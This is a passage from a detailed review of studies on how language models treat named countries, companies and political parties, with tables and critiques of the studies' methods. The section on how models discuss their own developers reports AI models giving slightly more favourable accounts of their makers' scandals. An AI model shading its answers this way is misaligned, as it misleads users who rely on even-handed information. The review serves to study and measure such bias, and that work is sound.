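| Switzerland | +0.58 |
| Finland | +0.56 |
| Venezuela | −0.53 |
| Russia | −0.54 |
| Syria | −0.91 |
| Gaza Strip | −1.01 |
| North Korea | −1.26 |

In all four tasks, the richest fifth of countries by GDP scored above average and the poorest fifth scored below. Wealth and being Western overlap so much that these figures can't show which one matters. Most of Latin America scored near neutral on credibility and urgency, with Venezuela the main exception, which hints that poverty alone is not enough for a bad score.

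Models also treated similar places alike. Western European countries got almost identical patterns of answers, and the patterns for African countries were more like one another than like those for most other countries. Island territories such as Réunion, Anguilla and Saint Helena formed a separate group, although they are in different oceans and have different governments. Little is written about some topics, such as Anguilla's record of keeping diplomatic promises, so a model may fall back on what it has learned about places of the same type.

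The contrast between rich and poor countries was sharpest for humanitarian urgency, where the weights treat low urgency as the most favourable label. Sweden therefore scores well if a model rates blocked aid deliveries as less urgent there than in Sudan. An aid agency that used such a model to rank reports would send help to Sudan first. The difference may still be an error, but it would harm Sweden, the country with the higher score.

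On international law, the split between West and South disappeared. Models were more likely to call a breach serious if the country was the United States, China, Russia or the United Kingdom, and they treated Ukraine and Taiwan more leniently. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that models associate prominence and military activity with breaking the law. Israel's score varied widely by task, averaging +0.149 over the other three tasks but −0.427 on international law (d = 1.160). Its average over all four is about 0.005, which alone would make Israel look like one of the most neutrally treated countries in the audit. North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, by contrast, scored badly in every task.

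### Language, model size and training

The researchers compared settings using the average absolute bias score, which measures how far entities' scores are from zero in either direction. Zero-shot prompts contain no labelled examples, and few-shot prompts contain several.

| Comparison | Average size of score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| English vs Russian and Chinese | 0.203 vs 0.088 and 0.085 | not given |
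| Larger vs smaller models | 0.105 vs 0.076 | 0.293 |
| Few-shot vs zero-shot prompts | 0.092 vs 0.074 | 0.184 |
| Numbers vs words as labels | 0.088 vs 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3 vs Qwen2.5 at the same size | 0.217 vs 0.182 | 0.054 |
| Base vs instruction-tuned models | 0.432 vs 0.346 (disputed below) | 0.086 |

The model version and the prompt format made almost no difference (d below 0.2), and the same entities did well or badly in all of these settings, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one prompt. Model size had a small effect, and the base version of Qwen3-14B was among the most polarised models despite being far smaller than several others.

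Settings with larger bias scores also tended to be more accurate. For countries, the average F1 was 0.745 in English, 0.718 in Russian and 0.640 in Chinese. Labelled examples and numerical labels both raised accuracy. This pattern would be expected if the bias score measures consistency, because random errors cancel out in the average and bring every entity's score closer to zero. English prompts may therefore show the same preferences more clearly without making them stronger.

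The same reasoning may explain why Abboud and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They had models analyse conflicts between countries in free text, and the larger model was more even-handed in both families that they tested at two sizes. On their scale from 0 to 15, the disparity fell from 4.53 to 2.87 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS and from 4.96 to 4.16 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Their scale measures how much two answers differ, while the bias score measures how reliably the differences favour the same entity, so a larger model could have smaller but steadier preferences. However, the larger GPT-OSS got its low figure partly by refusing to analyse either version of a scenario, which complicates the comparison.

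#### Chinese and Russian entities in their own languages

Elbouanani and colleagues report that Chinese entities score lower when the prompt is in Chinese than when it is in English, the opposite of what one might expect. But they give the scores as "0.021 vs -0.054", and if these are in the same order as the languages in their sentence, the score is higher in Chinese. They also report that Russian entities score lower in Russian (−0.031) than in English (0.001), and those figures match the claim.

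For the countries themselves, the appendix maps show that China scores more negatively in Chinese than in English, and Russia scores more negatively in both Russian and Chinese. The two Chinese figures are therefore almost certainly swapped, and should be 0.021 in English and −0.054 in Chinese. Both differences are small, with a d of 0.285 for Chinese entities and 0.167 for Russian ones.

The researchers conclude that the models carry over associations from English text to other languages. The results for Aya, which was trained largely on translated text, again support this, because its biases were as large in other languages as in English. But translation could also have shifted the scores. The researchers again used DeepL and had native speakers check the results, but a political term can be harsher in one language than its closest equivalent in another. *It's the Humans, Not the Data*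 (Bladon and Bent, 2026) also reports contrary evidence that five of seven instruction-tuned models moved toward China under Chinese prompts, though not by a statistically significant margin.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

The evidence that instruction tuning reduces bias has a more serious problem. The audit reports the same two figures, 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models, for two different measures. One passage gives them as how much a model's biases vary between languages (d = 0.434), and another gives them as the size of the biases (d = 0.086). Two different quantities are very unlikely to match to three decimal places in both groups, so one pair is probably a copying error, but the appendix doesn't show which.

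The figures seem to fit better in the passage about languages, because another comparison there has values of 0.246 and 0.375, while the other published averages for the size of bias range from 0.074 to 0.217. If they belong there, the audit contains no usable number for the effect of instruction tuning on bias. If they do measure the size of bias, the effect is negligible (d = 0.086).

The text also contradicts itself. It states that instruction-tuned models have smaller biases, then describes the biases of base models as "attenuated", which would make those the smaller ones. The remaining evidence is in the plots. According to Elbouanani and colleagues, these show larger deviations in the base versions of Llama-3-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B than in the instruction-tuned versions. In the fourth pair, Llama-3-8B, both versions stayed close to zero. Three pairs from two companies are weak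 evidence for a general claim about training, but they do suggest that the preferences already exist in base models, which Bladon and Bent dispute.

### Does the name override the evidence?

The researchers' best evidence for "prior-driven hallucination", in which a model's associations with a name override the text, is that models labelled sentences less accurately when the name had a strongly positive or negative score. They did best with names near the average. North Korea's F1 was 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below in the credibility task. Alexei Navalny's was 0.03 below average, so favourable associations also caused mistakes. All the countries in the poorest quarter had significantly lower accuracy. Harder sentences cannot explain this, because every country appears in the same sentences with the same right answers.

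For most names, the loss in accuracy was tiny. Replacing every name with "X" did not significantly change average accuracy, so the problem is concentrated in a minority of entities. That could be worse for users than a small general loss, because someone who tested a model on typical countries would find nothing wrong and then get unreliable labels for North Korea, Gaza, Syria and Western Sahara, where the reports may matter most.

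This argument's weak point is its assumption that the sentence alone settles the answer. In one example the researchers gave GPT-5.1, X releases a detailed transparency note and invites outside inspectors after months of opaque negotiations, and the label is "credible". A reader who learned that X was North Korea might reasonably wonder whether the inspectors would get to see anything, and the sentence does not rule out that doubt. The prompt encourages such doubts, because the model is supposed to assess the credibility of a country's action as an international policy analyst. A human analyst would take the country's record into account.

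This defence is harder to make for other tasks. The prompt about humanitarian crises asks for the level of urgency "described", which confines the question to the text, but this task had the sharpest contrast between rich and poor countries. Models were also less accurate on it than on the other three country tasks, so when the text was ambiguous, the name may have determined which of the neighbouring labels they chose. For sentiment, where the model only has to identify what the sentence expresses, most countries scored near zero. The name thus seems to have more influence when a task leaves more room for judgement.

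A test on simpler facts supports this. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examined whether three models relied on their memory of public figures when labelling text. Accuracy exceeded 96% for three of four personal attributes, even when the text conflicted with what the models remembered. Models can evidently follow the text over their memory when it states something plainly. Credibility and urgency are matters of degree, and remembered associations have more influence when a sentence only implies them. To separate errors from reasonable doubt, the researchers could have people label the templates with the name hidden and keep only those on which everyone agrees. If accuracy for North Korea still fell as much on that subset, the models would clearly be neglecting the evidence in the text.

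Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested no closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, because billions of paid requests would have cost too much. The 16 tested models gave similar results, so closed models plausibly share the pattern, but companies train those further in ways they do not publish, and newer models may also differ. Small changes of wording, such as "may" for "will", can also shift the scores. Using a thousand templates per task averages out most chance effects of wording, but not the effects of any wording patterns that GPT-5.1 repeated across all of them.

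The absence of free text matters more for ordinary users, who ask chatbots for explanations rather than labels. In the scenarios of Abboud and colleagues, answers about real countries in conflict or tension differed from those about control countries most in framing, meaning whether the model chose loaded or neutral words, which a one-word label cannot record. The countries involved differed too. The most uneven answers concerned China and Taiwan (5.33 on average) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and the least uneven concerned Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89), two of the world's poorest countries. A ranking of countries by classification scores is therefore a poor guide to where a model's written analysis will be slanted.

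## Companies and industries

For the company part of their 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues put 1,200 company names into about 4,100 sentences. GPT-5.1 listed 20 companies for each combination of ten industries and six regions, and the researchers found no errors in the 200 they checked by hand. Because each industry has the same mix of regions, a low score for defence firms can't be due to where they are based. But equal quotas also make fame vary with region, because a list of twenty African defence companies must include some that hardly anyone has written about, while twenty North American ones can all be well known.

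For each company, the model performed four tasks: labelling the sentiment a sentence expressed toward the company, the financial risk the sentence implied, the severity of a regulatory violation, and the quality of a product or service.

| Task | Labels, from most to least favourable | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | 0.777 |
| Financial risk | none, low, moderate, high | 0.619 |
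| Product or service quality | excellent, high, average, below average, poor | 0.542 |
| Regulatory violation | none, minor, moderate, major, severe, fraud | 0.375 |

In the violation task, a positive bias score means a name received more lenient labels than average. This task had the lowest accuracy of the twelve in the audit, and neighbouring labels such as "major" and "severe" overlap, as the labels for humanitarian urgency did.

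### Sectors and regions

Sentiment toward consumer goods and retail companies averaged +0.054, compared with −0.006 for the rest (d = 0.518). Pharmaceutical, real estate and defence companies averaged −0.044 (d = −0.41). The differences are small, well under a tenth of a standard deviation in any one sentence, but they persisted in all three languages.

Western companies averaged +0.045 and those of the Global South −0.023 (d = 0.596). "Western" probably means the 400 companies from Europe and North America, with Australian and Japanese firms counted among the rest, because scores average zero over the whole list and 400 companies at +0.045 almost exactly balance 800 at −0.023. Companies from Oceania, Africa and South America scored below European and North American ones. Since Australia and New Zealand are rich, Western countries, lack of fame may explain part of this gap better than prejudice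 against poor countries does. Llama-3-8B and some Qwen3 models were exceptions, giving African companies neutral or slightly positive scores.

Scores differ more between tasks than the averages show. Financial companies scored +0.103 on quality but −0.139 on violations (d = −1.696), so models rated their services generously and their breaches harshly. Agriculture and natural resources showed the opposite pattern, with −0.079 on quality and +0.101 on violations (d = 1.260). Averaged over these two tasks, both scores would be almost neutral, at −0.018 for finance and +0.011 for agriculture.

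The same reversal appeared by region and ownership. Models rated European and publicly traded companies well on quality but badly on violations, while African companies got lower ratings for quality and more lenient labels for violations. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that models treat visibility as a sign of wrongdoing. Newspapers cover both the products and the fines of a large listed bank, but they may never report a breach by a small agricultural firm. The lenient labels for African companies contradict the audit's conclusion, which lists legal evaluations among the areas where companies from the Global South consistently fare worse.

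### Google, PDVSA and TEPCO

The five highest and five lowest company scores were:

| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +0.82 | PDVSA | −0.59 |
| Microsoft | +0.69 | Zimbabwe Defence Industries | −0.54 |
| Coca-Cola | +0.64 | National Railways of Zimbabwe | −0.38 |
| LVMH | +0.64 | Military Industry Corporation | −0.34 |
| Toyota | +0.57 | TEPCO | −0.28 |

The regional gap and its Cohen's d imply a typical spread of only about 0.11, so Google is about seven times that distance above the average. The top five companies are all famous worldwide.

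TEPCO ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. PDVSA is Venezuela's state oil company, and the press has reported on its poor governance for years. Elbouanani and colleagues think press coverage of these problems may explain both companies' scores. If so, the meltdowns could count against TEPCO even in a sentence about a routine product launch.

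An event could plausibly explain TEPCO's low score, because Toyota's high score shows that models don't mark down Japanese companies in general. The explanation is less clear for PDVSA, since Venezuela was also among the five lowest-scoring countries. The two Zimbabwean names contain the country's name, and one also contains the word "Defence", so a model could penalise them based on the names alone. Comparing TEPCO with other Japanese power companies, and PDVSA with other Venezuelan firms, would help separate the effect of an event from that of a country or an industry. The audit reports no such comparison.

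Low accuracy was concentrated among state-owned and non-Western companies. Accuracy for the Ethiopian Defense Industry Main Department was 0.06 below average in the sentiment task, where the correct label should be clearest from the sentence.

### Ratings with and without the company's name

In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024), Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto had seven models rate about 10,000 Japanese earnings summaries from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each model rated every summary twice, once with the company's name in the instructions and once without. Including the name changed between 12% of a model's ratings (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 33% (GPT-3.5), almost always by one point. This range excludes the small model Qwen2-7B, which rarely gave a valid rating.

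Adding a company's name raised 13% of GPT-4o's ratings and lowered 5%, but it raised 3% of Claude 3 Haiku's and lowered 16%. The experiment had no control with invented names to detect whether a model gives higher ratings whenever a name is present, which would not be favouritism toward any particular company. Some of the unnamed versions may also have identified the company, since the sample text that Nakagawa and colleagues print, from Nissan's report, mentions "the Nissan Group".

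Their results on company size also need careful interpretation. They conclude that GPT-3.5 gave smaller companies lower ratings when given their names. But the companies whose ratings rose were smaller on average (−2.02 on the size measure) than those whose ratings fell (−1.80), which suggests the opposite. Qwen2-7B did appear to favour larger companies, but it gave few valid answers. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence that names can change ratings than of how much they affect current models' ratings.

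### Investment choices and brands

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested whether models lean toward certain stocks when the evidence is balanced. They chose 427 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each one. Every argument predicted a rise or fall of 5%. Six other models then chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per stock, with the arguments in random order. The preference score is

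π = |buys − sells| / 10

The score measures how strongly a model favors buying or selling, but not which of the two it favors. A model that buys eight times and sells twice scores 0.6, and so does one that buys twice and sells eight times. A model that chose at random, with equal probability, would still average about 0.25, because ten such choices usually split unevenly.

The leanings differed more between models than between sectors. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 (consumer defensive, such as food and household goods) and 0.96 (energy), while GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48. Four models showed a statistically significant gap between their highest and lowest sectors. However, Lee and colleagues chose those two sectors from eleven after seeing the scores, which makes a significant gap more likely to arise by chance.

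Company size gave a clearer result. DeepSeek-V3's score fell steadily from 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies to 0.67 for the smallest. The score is an absolute value, so DeepSeek could have firmly favored selling some of the largest companies. The result therefore doesn't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the model prefers large companies, but it does support their proposed cause, that models have firmer opinions about companies that have more text written about them.

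Other experiments do show which companies or brands models favor. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its total stock investment into Apple. Some concentration is reasonable because Apple is one of the world's largest companies, but putting that much into one stock is risky for an ordinary investor. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested one real skincare brand against nine invented ones with identical prices, ratings, review counts and ingredient descriptions. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, whereas an even-handed choice would have picked it a tenth of the time.

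That result is about recognition, since invented brands have no reputation. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) tested real brands and found that models linked local brands with negative attributes more than they did global brands. For GPT-4o, the association was 0.394 when the model chose an attribute for a brand and 0.570 when it chose a brand for an attribute, on a scale where 0 means no association. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", so it does not depend only on what models know about particular companies.

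### American and Chinese models on Chinese companies

A model can also be too favourable to a company because it has missed the bad news. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and China's DeepSeek R1 to describe 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and forecast their share prices and earnings six months ahead. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of about 12.5% of the average actual price, and its descriptions were more positive. Its average price error was also 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's, so its optimism did not come from better information.

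Cao and colleagues traced the gap to news coverage. The average company had about 27 articles in their database of Chinese financial news and fewer than two in the American equivalent. GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese, and slightly more pessimistic about companies whose good news had appeared mainly in Chinese. When the researchers gave both models summaries of the Chinese news, GPT-4.1 lowered its forecasts, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

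Two controls suggest that the gap is not simply a reaction to Chinese names. The models did not differ significantly on 5,844 American companies, or on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. The second control is weaker evidence, because a sample of 100 could miss a modest difference. Adding two years of Chinese news to the prompt removed the whole gap, from which Cao and colleagues infer that the news was absent from GPT-4.1's training text and not just poorly remembered. But that much news could easily outweigh a faint memory, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

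GPT-4.1's optimism is compatible with the low scores for non-Western companies in the name-swapping audit, because Elbouanani and colleagues compared companies within each model, while Cao and colleagues compared two models on the same companies. Both models could rate Chinese companies below American ones, with a smaller gap for GPT-4.1.

### How models discuss their own developers

AI companies have a stake in what their models say about them. For *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them. They registered their method in advance and used 25 prompts, such as requests to summarise a story or to say whether it justified a boycott. Model judges scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company, without being told which model had written it.

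Some companies' scandals are worse than others, and some models are more favourable to every company, so a simple average would mislead. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for both when measuring how much a company's models favoured their own developer. Suppose, using invented scores, that xAI's models average 3.0 on stories about xAI and 2.5 on other stories, while everyone else's models average 2.4 and 2.5. xAI's models are 0.5 points more favourable on stories about xAI and the others are 0.1 points less favourable, a difference of 0.6 points. Dividing that by the four-point width of the scale gives a partiality of 0.15, which is close to the real result for xAI. The full calculation also adjusts for the judge and the prompt.

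| Developer | Partiality to itself | Range across its three models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.130 to +0.183 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.048 to +0.133 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.037 to +0.057 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.031 to +0.047 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.003 to +0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.026 to +0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

Only the first four of the seven results are statistically significant. OpenAI's figure amounts to about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, a difference no user would notice in a single conversation. The judges showed no detectable favouritism toward their own developers, and adjusting for the date when each model's training data ended hardly changed the results. The figures for DeepSeek and Alibaba are each based on few stories, so they may not hold for other controversies.

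Disbelief may explain part of the effect. A keyword search flagged possible doubts that a story was real in 22% of the Anthropic models' replies about Anthropic and 9% of their replies about other companies. Finke and Casper also observe that the newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the margin was 0.001 for OpenAI and there was a tie for xAI.

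Swapping company names also gave mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged an AI company and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) by 2035. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not change its estimate when the post tagged OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google.

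Finke and Casper could not tell whether developers intended the partiality. An experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests one way it could arise unintentionally. Researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, and the models preferred the company associated with that identity by more than one standard deviation. A model's belief about who made it can therefore be enough to produce a preference, regardless of how its training text describes the company.

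### When a company's record should count

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort earnings reports by risk. A Canadian and a Zimbabwean railway operator file identical reports, with flat revenue, stable debt and an unchanged forecast. The model gives the Canadian company a 55% probability of "low risk" and 45% of "moderate". For the Zimbabwean company, the figures are reversed, so a shift of only ten percentage points changes the label. If the bank charges half a percentage point more for moderate risk, the Zimbabwean operator pays an extra $50,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

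These numbers are invented. The average gaps between regions are too small to change many labels. The risk of a changed label is greatest for reports near the boundary between two labels and for company names with extreme scores, such as National Railways of Zimbabwe.

A lender could reply that the model worked as it should, because an earnings report leaves out much that matters, including the stability of the currency, the state of the courts and how often similar companies default. There is some evidence that a company's identity carries useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the sentiment of the same earnings calls with and without identifying details. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.86, and the original scores explained slightly more of the stock market's reaction (an adjusted R² of 0.132 against 0.124).

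The gain is small, though, and some of it could come from market reactions in the model's training data. Nakagawa and colleagues checked whether companies whose ratings rose when the model was given their names later earned higher stock returns than those whose ratings fell. Over 60 trading days, the difference was significant at the 5% level for only one of the seven models. A model's sentiment toward an industry also reflects the violations journalists reported, which may differ from those companies committed. Banks may look worse than farms partly because regulators and reporters watch them more closely. If a bank already adds a premium for Zimbabwe elsewhere in its calculation, using the model's lower rating charges the company twice for the same risk.

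The lender's argument applies best to forecasts, including credit risk, share prices and the choice between two products with matching specifications but unknown reliability. It doesn't apply to sentiment, because a sentence praising TEPCO's customer service is positive whatever happened at Fukushima. Nor does it apply to the severity of a described violation, since the same accounting error is equally serious at a bank and at a farm. Whether it applies to product quality depends on the request. If a user asks what a set of reviews says about a product, only the reviews should count, but the maker's record is relevant if the user asks which product to buy. The audit's risk task is ambiguous. Its prompt asks for the risk "implied" by the sentence, which favours ignoring the name, but a bank using the same prompt would probably want to know how likely the company was to repay.

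## Political parties

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (January 2026) used motions from three national parliaments to separate a model's agreement with a party's policies from its reaction to the party's name.

### Asking a model to vote

The researchers collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands (2022 to 2024), 10,584 from Norway (2018 to 2024) and 2,480 from Spain (2016 to 2025), along with the votes of 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties. A motion usually opens with a preamble and a list of considerations in its favour. The researchers cut these and kept only the clauses that propose an action, so that persuasive language would not influence the models.

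In the baseline test, a model reads a motion and answers "for" or "against". The name test uses the same motion but changes the instruction to "Vote for or against the following motion from", followed by a party's name. The test names each party in the parliament as the sponsor in turn, so a model votes on each Dutch motion 16 times, once without a sponsor and once for each of the 15 parties. In the Spanish test, models can also abstain, like Spanish deputies.

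In all three countries, the models' baseline votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of conservative and far-right ones, such as Vox in Spain and the Party for Freedom (PVV) in the Netherlands. Agreement also depends on how readily a model votes for motions. A model that approved every motion would, whatever its politics, agree most with the parties that vote for the most motions.

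The researchers also derived a formula relating the parties' votes to the scores that political scientists give those parties, then applied it to the models' votes. This placed the models on the centre-left in economics. On social questions, however, the models scored about 5 to 6 in the Dutch test, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2.

### The entity-bias index

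The name test produces an entity-bias index (EBI) for each model and party:

EBI(x) = 100% × (1/n) Σ [R(x, i) − R(−, i)]

R(x, i) is the model's vote on motion i with party x as the sponsor, and R(−, i) is its vote on the same motion with no sponsor. A vote for the motion counts as 1 and a vote against as 0. The sum runs over all n motions.

In an invented example, a model votes for a Dutch motion to build more wind turbines when the prompt names no party, so R(−, i) is 1. When the PVV sponsors the motion, the model votes against it, which scores 0, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. When the Greens and Labour (GL-PvdA) sponsor it, the model still votes for it, so the difference is 0. The motion therefore lowers the PVV's total by one and leaves GL-PvdA's unchanged.

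If the PVV's name changed 300 of the 2,701 votes from "for" to "against" and 30 the other way, the index would be (30 − 300) / 2,701, or −10.0%. If 300 votes changed in each direction, the index would be zero, even though the name had affected more than a fifth of the votes. The published charts avoid this problem by showing the two directions separately, which in the first example would give +1.1% and −11.1%.

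The index has a ceiling that could make negative shifts look more common than positive ones. If a model supports 90% of motions with no named sponsor, adding a party's name can lower support by up to 90 points but raise it by only 10. The researchers corrected for this imbalance when they tested the effect of rewording the prompt, but not in the index itself. The index formula also has no value for an abstention, which makes the Spanish figures harder to interpret.

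### Results by model and country

The study tested eight general models and two national ones, NorskGPT for Norwegian and Aguila-7B for Spanish. The general models date from 2023 and 2024, and most have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results therefore describe systems far behind those that people use in late 2026.

Negative shifts were stronger than positive ones and followed ideology more closely. They mainly affected the Dutch VVD, SGP, PVV and Forum for Democracy, Norway's Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's People's Party and Vox. The table gives the main results for individual models.

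| Model | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | strongly negative for right-wing parties | strongly negative for right-wing parties | strongly negative for right-wing parties |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | clearly negative for the PVV | mildly positive across parties | clearly negative for Vox |
| Llama2-7B | positive, especially for left and centre-left parties and the agrarian BBB | positive | positive for all parties |
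| Mistral-7B | little negative shift | strongly negative for nearly all parties | little negative shift |
| deepseek-7b | mildly negative | mildly negative | strongly negative for almost all parties |

Mistral-7B's results in Norway and deepseek-7b's in Spain are hard to explain as political preferences, because the penalty applies to both left-wing and right-wing parties. These models may be less willing to support a motion whenever the prompt names a party. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) found a similar effect when a model played Spanish voters reading posts on X. Naming any leader lowered support compared with an anonymous post, though naming Vox's leader, Santiago Abascal, lowered it most.

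A fairer measure would compare each party with the average for its parliament. If a model's index were −20% for the People's Party and −18% for the average Spanish party, only two percentage points would be specific to the People's Party. The bias score in the name-swapping audit makes this adjustment, but the entity-bias index does not. The adjustment would probably matter less for GPT-4o-mini, because its negative shifts were concentrated on the right in all three countries.

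Random sensitivity to wording may also explain some of the smaller models' shifts. Rewording the prompt, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose", changed a noticeable share of the votes of Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama2-7B, but rarely changed those of the two GPT models. Adding a sponsor also changes the wording, so some of the smaller models' shifts may have little to do with parties. This explanation does not work for GPT-4o-mini.

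Models built for one country did not favor any particular group of that country's parties. NorskGPT, for example, became more supportive of motions from the Socialist Left and less supportive of those from the far-left Red Party and the Conservatives.

### When a party's name carries information

A party's name can help a reader understand an ambiguous text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. One of them, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", is hard to interpret without knowing which party wrote it. Four models from OpenAI and Meta classified each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four party names.

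The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The label describes the statement's stance on immigration, which the FPÖ opposes, so the models may have used the party's name to resolve the ambiguity. The FPÖ result is therefore not evidence of hostility to the party.

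In an earlier experiment with these statements, people reacted to party names in the same way, but only for the Greens and the FPÖ. The models reacted more strongly than people did, and also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. In comparable calculations, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and about 46 for models.

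This defence is weaker for parliamentary motions, because a clause that specifies what the government should do leaves less to guess. But the researchers removed considerations that often explain what a proposal is for, which may have made some motions more ambiguous. A human deputy might also distrust a rival party's reasons for proposing something harmless. Like a company's record, that distrust is relevant if the user wants to predict how a politician would vote, but not if the user wants a judgement of the proposal itself.

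### Choosing between two parties

In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare parties and leaders in the United States and India. In each prompt, they presented two sentences that differed only in the name and asked which was "more logically plausible". One set of 440 prompts linked the names to ordinary praise or criticism, such as "transparent decision making" or "rampant corruption". Another 440 described extreme acts, such as ending poverty within a single term or rigging a national election. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral answered both sets, giving 5,280 responses, each based on three attempts.

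The reported bias rates, all above 91%, mostly measure how rarely the models refused. A response counts as biased if the model picks one of the two names in each of the three attempts, and as unbiased if it refuses at least once. The scoring has no category for "equally plausible" and does not depend on which name the model picks. A model that chose between the names at random every time would therefore have a bias rate of 100%.

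Two more of the paper's conclusions depend on the same scoring. Three models had a bias rate of 100%, with exactly half of their associations positive and half negative. Kumar and colleagues interpret this even split as a sign of systematic bias, but any model that never refuses must produce it, because each set has equal numbers of positive and negative prompts. They also find it worrying that ordinary descriptions led to more bias than extreme acts. This happened because models refused fewer of the ordinary prompts, as one would expect from models trained to avoid defamatory claims.

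The prompts force a choice but do not determine its direction. Democrats received 600 positive and 43 negative associations, while Republicans received 48 positive and 580 negative. Random choices would have given the parties roughly equal numbers, so these counts are much better evidence of a partisan difference than the 91% figure. They do not show how strong the preference is, because a model gives the same answer whether it finds one sentence slightly or far more plausible.

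Kumar and colleagues present these counts as results for parties, but the counts probably come from comparisons of presidents. The published lists yield exactly 440 prompts per set if each of three Democratic presidents is paired with each of three Republican ones and the Indian leaders are paired similarly. Only 20 of those prompts compare the two American parties by name, and 10 of the 20 are positive. The comparisons of presidents include 108 positive prompts, so six models answering them would give 648 positive associations, which matches the reported 600 + 48.

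If so, the counts compare Joe Biden, Barack Obama and John F. Kennedy with Donald Trump, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, and part of the difference would be factual. "Multiple legal indictments" is more plausible for Trump than for Kennedy because prosecutors indicted Trump several times. No similar record shows which president had a "futuristic approach".

In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received both the most positive and the most negative associations, especially for extreme acts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models portray the BJP as prominent but controversial. The reason may be simpler. The prompts involve acts such as ending poverty or wrecking the economy, which a party can hardly do unless it is in power, and the BJP has governed India since 2014. A question about plausibility can therefore favour the ruling party for both good and bad acts without measuring sentiment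 toward it.

### Sweden's 2026 election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied chatbots as writing assistants before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026. They combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral version, a version asking why the policy was a good idea and a version asking why it was a bad one. The researchers sent every version to six models in July and August 2026, for a total of 148,302 prompts. All were in Swedish, and none named a party as the source of a proposal.

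The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the current GPT chat model. A smaller Gemini model labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). Two people are due to check a sample of 540 labels but have not finished, so nobody yet knows how accurate the labels are.

To compare models with parties, the researchers averaged the scores of the texts that answered the neutral prompts. Voting-advice websites supplied the parties' positions, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for it, 1 mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its average is

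(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.459

The Left Party's position is +2, so its distance from Grok on this issue is 2.459. The Social Democrats are at −2, a distance of 1.541. The other five models averaged +0.827, which puts them closer to the Left Party. The overall result is the average distance across the 97 issues on which all eight parties had a recorded position:

| Party, from left to right | GPT | Grok | Other four models |
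|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.78 | 1.92 | 1.71–1.73 |
| Green Party | 1.61 | 1.73 | 1.50–1.55 |
| Social Democrats | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.45–1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.54–1.58 |
| Liberals | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.55–1.57 |
| Moderates | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.58–1.60 |
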